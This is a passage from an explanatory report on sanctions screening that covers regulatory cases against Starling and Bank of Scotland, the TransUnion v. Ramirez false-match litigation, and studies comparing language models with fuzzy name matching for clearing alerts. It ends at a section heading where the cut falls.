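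The FCA had warned Starling earlier, in a letter of 11 March 2021, that it was screening customers only against sanctions records for people known to live in the UK or have links to it, although its own policy provided for much broader screening. The FCA also noted that Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person whose move to the UK the authorities didn't know about. The notice doesn't explain how a practice that the FCA had described in 2021 could be discovered as a technical fault almost two years later. People at the bank at least had reason to question the narrow screening long before they noticed the missing alerts.

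Starling corrected the configuration by 10 February 2023 and screened its 3.5 million active customers again over the next two weeks. This produced about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers. The FCA doesn't say how many were true matches, but at least one designated person had opened an account since December 2019.

The review also found that Starling screened existing customers only once every 14 days, and new ones only after they had opened an account. It didn't screen all its international payments, and it screened the rest with a tool designed for screening customers. Starling went back over nearly four million payments to look for past breaches, which generated 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. The work took 16 months and uncovered a number of potential breaches.

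In October 2024, the FCA announced a fine of £28,959,426, which reflected a discount for early settlement. The fine covers both the screening failure and 54,359 accounts that Starling opened for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. Starling accepted the findings and apologised.

OFSI fined Bank of Scotland for processing particular payments, whereas the FCA fined Starling partly for having inadequate controls. A British bank can therefore be fined for defective screening even if nobody shows that a designated person received any money.

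### Outdated lists and poor configuration elsewhere

Both kinds of failure occur at other firms. According to the FCA's 2026 findings, the suspected breaches that firms reported came most often from weak screening, including outdated or badly maintained lists and poorly configured rules.

One retail bank, like Bank of Scotland, processed payments after the UK had sanctioned a customer or counterparty, because its rules for similar sounds and spellings didn't recognise legitimate variants of the name. A wholesale bank's filter raised alerts for ship names only if they had a prefix or a particular format, so it missed the same names in a simpler form.

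Even an ideal name-matching algorithm will miss transactions that never reach it. At another wholesale bank, data stopped passing between two internal systems, and a set of transactions went unscreened for an extended period. Routine monitoring didn't detect this, and the bank found out only through a later internal review.

Some firms couldn't explain their own systems. The FCA found that firms or their vendors had excluded whole categories of list data from screening, and some firms couldn't show that senior managers had recently reviewed those decisions. When certain names produced no alert, several firms had to ask the vendor why. Such a firm could be screening as narrowly as Starling did without knowing it.

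The FCA doesn't report how many firms had each problem, so its findings don't show how common the problems are. The firms it examined may also not be typical, and their results improved during the testing. Still, the variety of failures suggests that a bank needs to check more than how well its software matches names to establish that its screening works.

### Why reviewing alerts cannot reveal these misses

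A bank catches a designated person only if the software raises an alert and the reviewers then handle it correctly. The share it catches is therefore the product of two rates:

share caught = share that raise an alert × share of those alerts handled correctly

Suppose that 100 designated people try to open accounts, the software flags 90 of them, and reviewers correctly escalate 95% of the alerts. The bank catches 85.5 people on average. Perfect reviewers would raise that to 90 at most. At Starling, the software could recognise only 39 of the 3,088 people on the list. If all of them were equally likely to apply, even perfect reviewers would have missed almost 99%. The true figure was probably lower, since people with UK links are more likely to want a UK account, but the software would still have severely limited how many people reviewers could catch.

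Ordinary quality control measures only the second rate. Many banks ask a senior analyst to recheck a sample of closed alerts, which can reveal reviewers' mistakes but not customers the software never flagged. During Starling's seven months without alerts, there were no closed alerts on individual customers to sample, no backlog of them and no false positives, so the system would have looked excellent by those measures alone.

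The same problem affects the many firms that told the FCA they had found no true matches among their clients. Most of these firms may have had no designated customers, but a firm with defective screening could report the same result. To tell which explanation is correct, a firm has to run names it knows are on the list through the whole system and see whether they raise alerts.

Configuration errors also repeat more consistently than individual human errors usually do. If 20 analysts each review one designated person, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of missing the match, they will catch 18 on average. If all 20 names have spellings the software can't handle, it will miss every one. Screening them again won't help unless the name, the list or the configuration changes. Bank of Scotland's system raised no sanctions alert on the account between 6 and 24 February.

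Human errors can spread too, as when PayPal's reviewers copied one another's mistakes. But once a bank finds a software error, it can correct it everywhere. Starling fixed its configuration in 11 days and then rechecked every active customer. Correcting a mistaken habit among hundreds of analysts would take longer, and the bank might never be sure it had succeeded.

An AI agent that reviews alerts would share both properties. If it wrongly treats a certain spelling as a different name, it may repeat the mistake for many customers until someone notices and corrects it. Like human reviewers, it would also see only the customers whom the software had flagged, so even an excellent agent at Starling in 2022 would not have caught the customers the software missed.

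Agents could still help indirectly. If an agent could review alerts cheaply and recognise transliterated names reliably, which Huyut's experiment measures, a bank could lower its threshold and catch some of the people its software now misses. This would work only if the lists are complete and the data reach the system.

More alerts can also cause breaches if a bank lacks the capacity to review them. In August 2026, OFSI fined Citibank's London branch £4.73 million, mostly for breaches in 2022, when the many new Russia sanctions put its alert handling under significant strain. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* on that case, delays in reviewing and escalating alerts, along with some human error, appear to have contributed to the breaches.

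## TransUnion v. Ramirez: customers wrongly labelled as possible matches

Bank of Scotland and Starling failed to recognise people who were on the list. Screening can also flag people who aren't on it, and they suffer if somebody acts on the alert before anyone has cleared it. On 27 February 2011, a Nissan dealer in Dublin, California, refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report linked him to OFAC's list. He sued TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, and the case went to the US Supreme Court. *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) gives the facts and settles who could claim damages.

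### A match on two names

In 2002 TransUnion began offering an add-on to the credit reports it sells to banks, landlords and car dealers. It flagged consumers whose names matched a name on OFAC's list. An outside company's software compared only first and last names. When a car dealer ran a credit check on Ramirez and his wife, his report carried the line "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE". The salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy the car in her own name.

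The same report contained enough information to clear him. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case before the Supreme Court did, describes this information in an opinion that TransUnion (2020) attached to its petition.

| Person | Date of birth |
|---|---|
| Sergio L. Ramirez, the customer | 1976 |
| Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, listed | 22 November 1951 |
| Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, listed | 14 January in the 1960s (last digit of the year missing) |

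Both listed men were at least six years older than Ramirez, and neither had a middle name beginning with L. The dealer had sent TransUnion Ramirez's full name, birth date, social security number and address, according to Plaintiff Magazine, a trade publication for lawyers who bring such cases. TransUnion could have compared the birth dates before it sent the report. It already used at least one identifier besides the name to match other records, such as tax liens and bankruptcies.

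TransUnion also knew about the problem. In 2005 Sandra Jean Cortez sued it after a false alert held up her car purchase for hours. She was born in May 1944, and the woman on the sanctions list, Sandra Cortes Quintero, was born in June 1971. The jury awarded Cortez $800,000 and wrote on the verdict form that TransUnion should completely revamp its practices. The judge cut the award to $150,000. In August 2010 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld the verdict and called the failure to compare birth dates "reprehensible". Two months later, OFAC warned TransUnion that a product without basic checks could harm innocent consumers.

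TransUnion responded by changing "match" to "potential match", although Ramirez's report three months later still had the old wording. It also began requiring first and last names to match exactly, which cut its false positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in TransUnion's appendix. These figures appear to be shares of the people screened, not of the alerts, because TransUnion couldn't show that any of its alerts had ever been correct. By comparison, Starling's software raised one alert for every 73 customers, or about 1.4%, when the bank rescreened them all.

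Requiring identical names is a risky way to reduce false positives, because TransUnion's new test would have missed Bank of Scotland's customer. Comparing birth dates would have cleared both Cortez and Ramirez without stricter name matching.

### Who could claim damages

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, who had asked TransUnion for their credit files between January and July 2011 and received a letter calling them a potential match. During those months TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors. Both sides agreed on these numbers before trial.

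The jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the Act by failing to follow reasonable procedures, leaving the alerts out of the files it sent to consumers, and not enclosing a summary of their rights with the letters about the alerts. The jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. The Ninth Circuit lowered the punitive damages, bringing the total to about $40 million.

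By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that only people who had suffered concrete harm could claim damages in federal court. The 1,853 had suffered such harm because TransUnion had told businesses that they might be terrorists or drug traffickers, which is much like defamation. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, found no such harm to the other 6,332 and compared their alerts to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer. Only Ramirez could sue on the two claims about the mailings. At the Ninth Circuit's amount per person, the 1,853 would have received about $9.1 million in total, but the Court sent the case back without setting an amount.

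The plaintiffs argued that many of the 6,332 had probably been harmed too. They reasoned that people tend to ask for their credit file when they are about to borrow, so TransUnion had probably sent out many of these people's reports in other months. Kavanaugh called this a serious argument but said the plaintiffs should have proved it. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought it enough that TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the reports in only seven months. He added that receiving a letter calling you a potential terrorist is itself harmful.

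The ruling set no general rule for screening. The majority assumed that TransUnion had broken the Act and decided only who had been harmed enough to sue. It didn't decide whether a firm may match on names alone or whether a person must check each match. The Cortez decision comes closer to setting a standard, because the Third Circuit held that a jury could reasonably fault TransUnion for not checking birth dates. But Cortez concerned the accuracy of credit reports, not how a bank should screen its own customers.

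### What a false match costs the customer

Besides losing the sale, Ramirez was embarrassed in front of his family and then had trouble finding out what had happened. The Treasury referred him to TransUnion, whose staff repeatedly told him that his report had no OFAC alert, although the company had sent one to the dealer. The file that TransUnion mailed him on 28 February didn't show the alert either, so he thought the problem might be over. In a letter sent the next day, TransUnion told him he was a potential match, but not how to dispute it. He cancelled a family holiday in Mexico and consulted a lawyer. TransUnion removed the alert only after he wrote to demand it.

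We don't know how typical Ramirez's experience was, because the trial covered how a business treated only one class member, him. Some businesses may have seen from the birth dates on other customers' reports that they weren't the people on the list, and served them. Others may have refused customers without giving the reason, so those customers wouldn't have known there was anything to complain about.

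When a bank screens its own customers, a false match can also delay a payment or lead the bank to close an account. Neither lawsuit involved these harms, but the customer could have the same difficulty learning the reason. Someone whose payment is late can't correct the mistake by sending her passport if she doesn't know the bank has confused her with someone else. EU law will give customers a right to have some automated decisions explained and to challenge them.

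A firm has little financial reason to avoid these harms. The Nissan salesman risked a heavy fine for his employer if he sold to a designated person, but only a lost sale if he turned away an innocent one, and he made the sale anyway. A bank that compares the cost of a review with the penalty for a miss also leaves out the customer's lost time and embarrassment, because the bank doesn't bear them. Damages can change that calculation, but the Supreme Court's decision made them harder to win for people who can't prove what happened to them.

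### Do some names attract more false alerts?

Software flags people whose names resemble those on the list, so we should expect it to flag more innocent people from communities whose names are common there, even if it applies the same formula to everyone. Ramirez and Cortez both have Spanish surnames, though two plaintiffs don't establish a pattern. Naming customs may also increase false matches, because an entry with two surnames has two chances to match an innocent person if the software accepts either one. Both listed men had two surnames, and the software matched Ramirez to them on only one.

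A bank's overall rate of false alerts can be low even when the rate for one group of customers is much higher. Suppose that 5,000 of a bank's 100,000 customers have the kind of names that are common on the sanctions list. If the software wrongly flags 4% of them and 0.1% of the other customers, it flags 200 people in the first group and 95 in the second. Only about 0.3% of all customers are wrongly flagged, but about two-thirds of them belong to a group that makes up 5% of customers.

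Those figures are invented, and the nearest real measurements are of missed matches. Huyut created 200 synthetic customers for each of several kinds of name, based on people on the UK and EU lists, and ran them through fuzzy matching with a threshold of 85. The software recognised every customer whose name was spelled exactly as on the list, 90.5% of those with Turkish spellings of Russian and other Cyrillic names, and only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. He then added a second method that compares names by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar names get similar numbers. This raised the two lower figures to 96% and 74%.

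Software for a related task also has unequal error rates. *Behind the Mask* (2022) tested systems that find names in text to hide them. The systems missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than Hispanic and white names of the same length. They missed 42% of first names that could also be ordinary words, compared with 24% of other first names, and the size of this increase differed between groups. For example, the miss rate for "Joy" was 60% lower than for "Blessing", a name associated with Black Americans.

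Both studies break down only their miss rates by kind of name, so they don't show how unequally screening burdens innocent people. If a bank lowers its threshold to catch the 31% of Arabic names missed in Huyut's study, many of the extra alerts will probably fall on innocent customers with Arabic names. That group would then have both more misses and more false positives than others. A bank could check this by screening equal numbers of people known to be innocent from each group and counting the alerts.

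### Would a human check or better data have prevented the harm?

Requiring a person to check every match, a common response to such cases, does not ensure that the check happens. The salesman saw Ramirez's match and had the birth dates in the report, but he refused to look into it further. TransUnion evidently expected its clients to do the checking, since its letters explained that financial institutions must verify a potential match. The salesman treated the match as already verified, although nobody had checked it.

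A trained TransUnion employee with authority to remove the alert could have helped by comparing the dates before the report went out, which would have taken less than a minute. But a credit check runs while the customer waits at the dealership. If thousands of alerts had to queue for a manual check, many innocent people might have avoided a refused sale but would have waited for hours, as Cortez did.

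The other response is to have the system use more of the evidence it already has. This would clearly have worked for Ramirez and Cortez, without any wait. Their cases were not unusually easy, because two people who share a name rarely share a birth date. Suppose that each of the 8,185 class members had one namesake on the list, and that birth dates were spread evenly over 50 years. Comparing only the years would leave about 164 alerts. Comparing full dates would leave fewer than one on average, or about seven if the software accepted 15 slightly different dates to allow for typing errors. The real numbers would be higher, because some list entries give only part of a date.

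Huyut's experiment shows why that tolerance matters. He gave half of the listed people small errors in their birth dates, so a rule that cleared everyone whose date was not identical to the listed one let through 49% of the listed people who had raised an alert. A rule that cleared people only when the dates really conflicted let through none, apart from some whom he had given a conflicting date by mistake, and it still cleared 82% of the innocent customers with alerts (1,355 of 1,653). The remaining 298 shared a listed person's birth date but had a different surname. Clearing them requires judging whether two surnames are different names or two spellings of one, and language models may be able to take over part of that work.

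Comparing dates also fails when the payment message or the customer's file has no usable date. A reviewer who sees only the same two names can do no better than the software, so her check would just add a delay. She can help when she has access to another file or can ask the customer for identification.

Once a firm has cleared someone, it should also avoid flagging him again for the same reason. TransUnion kept the alert on Cortez for years despite her efforts to remove it. But if a firm records only that it cleared a customer, later reviewers may repeat the mistake PayPal's staff made when they relied on a colleague's decision to clear Cire. The record should include the dates the reviewer compared, so that the next reviewer can check them, and the firm should compare them again whenever OFAC changes the entry.

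## Tests of language models against conventional name matching

Comparing birth dates would have cleared Ramirez, but it can't establish whether two spellings are the same name. Fuzzy matching often can't either, because it only compares characters. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models do better. They found that the models produce far fewer false positives, but the evidence is mixed on misses, which cost a bank much more.

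### The Federal Reserve staff study

In September 2025 Allen and Hatfield, who work at the Federal Reserve Board, published a staff working paper comparing language models with fuzzy matching. The paper doesn't represent the Board's views. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four other strings. This gave 2,756 comparisons for each model, half of them true matches.

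| Case type | Second string | Example for "Mellat Insurance Company" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear positive | The same string | Mellat Insurance Company |
| Positive close match | A variant of the same name | Mellat Ins. Co. |
| Negative close match | A similar but different name | Mellot Insurance Corp. |
| Clear negative | A name picked at random | Any unrelated name |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the close variants in batches of about 25, which Allen and Hatfield reviewed. They left GPT-4o out of the main test so that no model would judge its own variants. The test covered a larger and a smaller model from each of four families: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Mistral AI's Mistral and Amazon's Nova. Each model received a few examples of matches and non-matches in its prompt and had to return a score from 0 to 100.

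The fuzzy baselines included Levenshtein distance and Jaro-Winkler. Two others, token sort and token set, rearrange the words before comparing them, so word order matters less. The best baseline was a weighted ratio, which chooses among several measures based on the strings' lengths. Before applying it, Allen and Hatfield removed punctuation and expanded common abbreviations, such as "ltd" to "limited".

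On average across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than this baseline and detected 11% more true matches. The 11% is a relative gain, so if the baseline found 80 matches out of 100, the larger models would find about 89. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives than the baseline and detected about as many true matches as the larger ones. Before cleaning, the models detected 40% more true matches than the average fuzzy measure, and cleaning alone cut that difference to about 17%. A bank could therefore get much of the improvement in detection from better cleaning, but not the reduction in false positives.

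The Mellat example shows why fuzzy matching performs poorly. Edit distance gives the true variant, "Mellat Ins. Co.", a score of 54.2, and the different name, "Mellot Insurance Corp.", a score of 79.2. After the study's cleaning routine, which expands "Co." and "Corp." but not "Ins.", the true variant scores 75.0 and the different name 71.4. A threshold of 80 would still miss the true variant. The language models mostly scored true variants above 90 and different names below 10.

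Because the models' scores lay near the two ends of the scale, raising the threshold from 80 to 95 hardly changed their results. Allen and Hatfield see this as an advantage because a bank could set a high threshold without losing many matches. The drawback is that if a language model scores a true match at 5, no sensible threshold will recover it, whereas a bank that uses fuzzy matching and worries about misses can lower its threshold to catch more people.

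The 92% figure also depends on what counts as a false positive. "Mellot Insurance Corp." is a non-match in this test because GPT-4o wrote it to be one. A bank that sees the name in a payment can't know whether it belongs to another company or is a misspelling of Mellat. At Bank of Scotland, a few changed letters hid a designated person. Some of the models' apparent success may therefore come from dismissing names that a careful reviewer would check.

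Allen and Hatfield tested no names of individuals, because OFAC's lists contain many transliterations of them and the study did not cover phonetic similarity. They also used data only from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, ten countries they chose partly because they could check the languages. The most common origin languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, so the study provides little evidence about a customer like Tarek Selmani. Developers have since replaced the models it tested, though newer models don't always match records better.

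### How a cascade saves time

The larger models were more accurate than the fuzzy measures but more than 10,000 times slower. They took 180 seconds on average for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy measures took about seven milliseconds. At this rate, a model that handled pairs one at a time would need about 30 years for the two billion pairs of the invented bank with 300,000 customers.

Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which cheap methods settle the easy pairs and only the doubtful ones reach a language model:

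1. If the two strings are identical, the system returns 100 and stops.
2. Otherwise it calculates the weighted ratio. Below 45 it returns 0, and above 98 it returns 100.
3. If the ratio lies between these bounds, a language model scores the pair.

The cascade cut the larger models' average runtime by 45%, to 99 seconds, with almost no change in accuracy. It took 49 seconds with the fastest of the larger models. Allen and Hatfield chose the bounds of 45 and 98 based on how the ratio related to results in their data, so a bank would need to set its own bounds and check them on new cases.

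How much time a cascade saves depends on how many pairs are easy. Half the pairs in the study were easy because the second string was either identical to the first or unrelated to it. When a bank screens its customers against a whole list, nearly every pair is unrelated, so the saving would be far greater. The saving would be small when a model reviews alerts, because a pair only raises an alert if it scores well above 45. Allen and Hatfield expect payment screening to need a cascade because some payments must go through within seconds, while account opening leaves time to use language models more widely.

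The second step can also discard true matches before they reach the model. A name in Cyrillic shares no letters with the same name in Latin script, so its ratio would be close to zero unless the bank converted it first. Even within Latin script, fuzzy matching at a threshold of 85 missed many of Huyut's Turkish spellings of Arabic names. A bound of 45 would lose fewer of them, but the Federal Reserve data contain no such names, so they can't be used to measure how many.

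### OpenSanctions Pairs

Reviewers usually have more to compare than a name. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested models on whole records, which may include birth dates, addresses and identity numbers. They published 755,540 labelled pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. The pairs come from OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists, registers of politicians and similar sources into one database. Its analysts had judged about two-thirds of the pairs while looking for duplicate records.

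The main metric is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of a method's matched pairs that are true matches, and recall, the share of all true matches that the method finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher, which combines 18 similarity measures, scored 91.3%. GPT-4o scored 99.0%, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 98.8% with a few examples in the prompt. A DeepSeek model small enough for a bank to run itself scored 98.2% with a tuned prompt. The table gives results for the standard prompt without examples, as errors per 10,000 pairs.

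| Method | F1 | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 91.3% | 1,410 | 40 |
| DeepSeek (14 billion parameters) | 97.8% | 300 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 90 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 130 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 60 | 610 |

The rule-based matcher had the lowest F1 score but missed the fewest true matches. OpenSanctions had set the matcher's threshold low because it preferred extra work for analysts to missed matches. F1 weights false matches and missed matches equally, so it is a poor guide for a bank that faces a large penalty for a miss and a small cost for a review. Claude Opus 4.5 made the fewest false matches in the table but missed about 8% of the true ones. It missed no fewer than the older GPT-4o, so a bank can't assume that upgrading its model will reduce misses.

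The rule-based matcher typically erred by giving too much weight to similar names. For example, it gave a score of 0.98 to two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, although their identity numbers, addresses and fathers' names differ. The language models were better at detecting such conflicts. Their errors came mainly from names in different scripts and from small slips in the data, such as a date off by one, which they treated as proof that the records described different people.

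F1 also depends on how common true matches are. In this dataset 76.9% of the pairs match, so a program that always answered "match" would score 87%. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are true, and each method keeps its error rates from the test. The rule-based matcher would escalate about 6,100 innocent customers and miss 0.6 designated ones on average. GPT-4o would escalate about 390 and miss 0.9. The lower share of true matches would alone reduce GPT-4o's F1 score from 99% to 34% and the matcher's from 91% to 3%.

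At the earlier figures of $50 per review and $377,700 per miss, GPT-4o would be cheaper than the rules, because it saves about $285,000 in reviews and adds about $117,000 in expected penalties. The rules would be cheaper only if a miss cost more than about $920,000. This estimate is rough, because the difference in misses is small enough to be partly chance and a bank's alerts may be harder or easier than these pairs.

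The remaining third of the pairs came from an automatic process, which is another reason for caution. When analysts merged two records of a politician, for example, the software also merged the records of the office he held. All these pairs are true matches, and they raise the scores. If GPT-4o got every one of them right, it missed about 1.6% of the true matches that analysts had judged, compared with 0.9% of all true matches in the full test. The models may also have seen some of the records in training, because the sources are mostly public.

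Smith and colleagues conclude that accuracy on pairs is approaching a practical ceiling. That seems plausible for pairs in Latin script. But only 3.8% of the pairs compare a name in Latin script with a name in another script, so a model could get all of these wrong and still reach about 96% accuracy.

### An example in which the two methods disagree

OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes a case from its own work. Two Austrian records carry these titles:

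- Ersatzmitglied der Gemeindevertretung von Schlins
- Ersatzmitglied der Gemeindevertretung von Schruns

Both titles mean "substitute member of the municipal council of", followed by the name of a village. OpenSanctions' structured matching gave the pair 0.97. Edit distance gives a similar score, 95.9 out of 100, because the titles differ by only two substitutions in 49 characters. Only the village names matter here, and the same two substitutions give them a score of 71.4 when they are compared without the long shared wording.

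The language model correctly rejected the match, because Schlins and Schruns are different villages. If the two words were transliterations of one surname, however, the two-letter difference might not matter, and rejecting the match would be a miss. Models sometimes misjudge whether a difference matters. OpenSanctions reports that they have had trouble with cases where a minister of defence later becomes prime minister, because the jobs are so different.

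For this reason OpenSanctions runs two models on each pair. One proposes a decision, and the other looks for reasons to distrust it. If they disagree, a person decides. This method caught a proposed merger of the records of two Chinese politicians who shared a name, birth month and ethnicity but represented different regions, Ningxia and Gansu. It can't catch mistakes that both models make.

### Names of individuals

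A study from India covers the kind of name that Allen and Hatfield left out. In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) tested 50,000 pairs of personal names from identity checks at Dream11, a fantasy sports platform. Indian names vary in spelling and word order between documents, and some records run the parts of a name together. Edit distance missed about 30% of the true matches, GPT-4o missed 8%, and the best system missed 1.1%. That system was a small Llama model that they had trained first to split a name into its parts and then to compare two names.

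The system also answered 99% of requests within 120 milliseconds, so a small specialised model may be fast enough where a large general one isn't. But these are Dream11's own figures, from private data. The company has stopped reviewing matches by hand and lets customer service handle the few users whom the model wrongly rejects. A bank couldn't rely on complaints to reveal its model's errors, because a sanctioned person whom the model missed would have no reason to complain.

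### Names in different scripts

*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that the weakness across scripts can be severe. The paper uses 601 pairs of names that belong to the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, with each name written in both Latin script and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recognised 35.1% of the pairs when both names were in Latin script and only 8.5% when both were in Devanagari. It rejected over 98% of the pairs that belonged to different people.

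Both success rates are low partly because nobody can infer a pseudonym from a spelling, which makes the task harder than ordinary transliteration. The drop between the scripts is more relevant to banks, because the people and the question stayed the same. The models also made different kinds of errors. Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, accepted 92% of the true pairs in Devanagari but also about 75% of the false ones. In a bank, Qwen would miss designated people, while Gemma would give reviewers too many false positives to check.

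Qwen's internal scores distinguished true matches from false ones much better than its answers did. True pairs usually scored higher, but most still scored too low for the model to answer yes. Gopal and colleagues added a single constant to every score and tested the change on 120 pairs they had set aside. The share of true matches accepted rose from 5.8% to 80.8%, and the share of false matches accepted rose from 0.8% to 5.0%. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can read these scores and could set a separate cut-off for each script.

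Automatically converting the names to Latin letters is a simpler remedy, but it didn't reliably help. The five conversion methods produced the customary Latin spelling for less than 5% of the names. The models in this study were small and mostly dated from 2024 or 2025, and none of the pairs came from sanctions lists, so the percentages don't apply to a current model screening Arabic or Russian names. They are still a reason for a bank to test each script separately.

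Newer models can be more cautious when they have only names. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on people from the Mongol Empire and its surroundings, whose names survive in several languages and scripts. The models could answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous". On names alone, the Sol version of GPT-5.6 answered "ambiguous" for 96% of 316 pairs and was right about all the rest. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, always chose "same" or "different" and was right 67% of the time.

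Chen and Zhang then added a description of each person from historical sources to 108 of the pairs. Sol's share of correct answers rose from 5% to 99%, and Gemini's from 20% to 100%. Chen and Zhang had chosen pairs with good evidence about both names, which a payment message often lacks. Still, the result supports using an agent that looks up further details rather than a model that sees only two names. It also supports letting the model answer "ambiguous", since a bank can then escalate the alert.

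A language model can compare only the pairs of names that an earlier search passes to it, so screening across scripts also needs a better search. *Symphonym* (Gadd, 2026) describes one for place names. It uses embeddings that represent how a name sounds, whichever of 36 writing systems it is written in. In a test with 137 medieval Hebrew and Arabic place names, it ranked the right match first 89.3% of the time, compared with 81.5% for edit distance after conversion to Latin letters. But simple string measures did better than the embeddings within Latin script. If personal names behave the same way, a bank would do best to keep fuzzy matching for Latin names and add a phonetic search for names in other scripts.

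### Why matching records is a narrower task than clearing an alert

In all these tests, the task is to decide whether two names or records belong to the same party. To clear an alert, a reviewer must instead find clear evidence that they belong to different parties. The difference matters most when there is little evidence. If a payment message contains only the name "Tariq Selmani", a matching program that must return either a match or a non-match may reasonably return a non-match, because most people with that name aren't on a sanctions list. A reviewer under a policy like the one in Huyut's experiment can't clear the alert on that basis and has to escalate it.

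A clearing policy also defines what counts as evidence. Smith and colleagues' standard prompt resembled such a policy in telling models to treat two records as the same unless they found a contradiction, but it gave "different dates" as an example of a contradiction and made no exception for small errors. A model that rejected the Tarek Selmani match because the birth years differed by one year would have been following that prompt. Under Huyut's policy the same answer would be a miss, so a model's matching score doesn't show how well it applies a bank's rules.

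Clearing a customer can also take several matching decisions. In the OpenSanctions test, GPT-4o wrongly matched about 4% of the non-matching pairs. At that rate, a customer who triggers five false alerts has about an 18% chance of being escalated at least once, if the errors are independent.

Some reviews depend on facts that aren't in either record. Bank of Scotland's reviewer correctly matched the customer to the designated person, then wrongly concluded that the UK had lifted its sanctions. Even a perfect matching program would not have prevented that mistake.

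## A pre-registered test of language models clearing alerts

In November 2026, Huyut tested whether language models could do the whole job of a level 1 analyst, who applies a written policy to each alert and either clears or escalates it. He used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Turkish banks need models they can run themselves because they must keep their main computer systems in the country and may send personal data abroad only under strict conditions. The models escalated far fewer innocent customers than a fixed rule that followed the same policy, but they also cleared about 2% of the designated people whose alerts they reviewed. The rule at first seemed no better at catching designated people, but only because of a mistake in the test data.

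### Customers, alerts and reviewers

Huyut started from the 7,103 entries on the UK and EU lists and generated 12,200 synthetic customers, of whom 1,200 were designated people and 11,000 were innocent. He had also planned to include OFAC's SDN List, but his computer couldn't reach the download server on the day he registered the study.

The designated customers' names took six forms, such as an alias, a Turkish spelling or a version with typing errors, and each form had 200 customers. Half of the customers had the same birth date as on the list. The other half had a birth date with a small error that the policy tolerates: the day and month swapped, the year off by one, or one digit of the day changed.

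Some of the innocent customers were namesakes, who had a designated person's name but were born at least five years earlier or later. Others, the near-name customers, had a designated person's birth date and a similar-looking family name. The rest represented the general public and had random birth dates.

Two screening channels raised the alerts. The first used fuzzy matching with a threshold of 85, on a measure that ignores word order. The second compared embeddings of the names, including names in their original script, and added close entries that fuzzy matching had not flagged. Fuzzy matching alone raised 5,823 alerts, and the two channels together raised 7,383.

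The reviewers then applied the 291-word bank policy, which allows them to clear an alert only if the birth dates truly conflict or the names are truly different. Three of the reviewers were models: deepseek-v4.1-flash, qwen3.8-flash-next and gemma-4-31b. Each received one alert at a time, classified the name as the same, a variant or different, and the date as a match, a minor discrepancy or a conflict, then gave a decision and a reason. If a reply was unreadable, the system escalated the alert.

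The test also ran three fixed rules on the same alerts. One escalated every alert, and another escalated only customers whose birth date exactly matched the listed one. The third, the policy rule, cleared customers whose birth date conflicted with the listed one under the policy. It escalated everyone else flagged by fuzzy matching, because it could not distinguish a different surname from another spelling of the same one.

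### What Huyut fixed in advance

Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data may drift towards one that gives the answer they hoped for. Pre-registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers write down their hypotheses, design and analysis before they begin (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021, *Preregistering NLP research*). Readers can then distinguish a test of a prediction from a pattern noticed afterwards. Researchers may depart from the plan if they report and explain the change.

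Huyut wrote his plan before giving any model the study data and recorded hashes of it, short codes that change if anyone edits the file. A hash alone doesn't show when someone computed it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which a public website records the time. Huyut also ran a pilot with 2,220 other customers and required each model to give readable answers at least 90% of the time. He dropped a fourth model, glm-5.3, because it did so only 59.3% of the time, as its hidden reasoning used up the space for its answer.

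The main safety test compared each model's miss rate with the policy rule's. Huyut used a non-inferiority test, since an ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference simply because the study is too small. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains that a non-inferiority test starts from a margin, the largest disadvantage that would still be acceptable. The new method passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

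Huyut set the margin at 2 percentage points. If a model's miss rate were 1 point higher than the rule's, the model would pass with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7 points but fail with one from −0.3 to 2.3, because the true difference could plausibly exceed 2 points. Axelsson says researchers should always justify their margin, but Huyut does not. Two points is generous for sanctions screening, since it could allow a model to clear almost 20 more designated people per 1,000 than the rule.

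### Misses and workload

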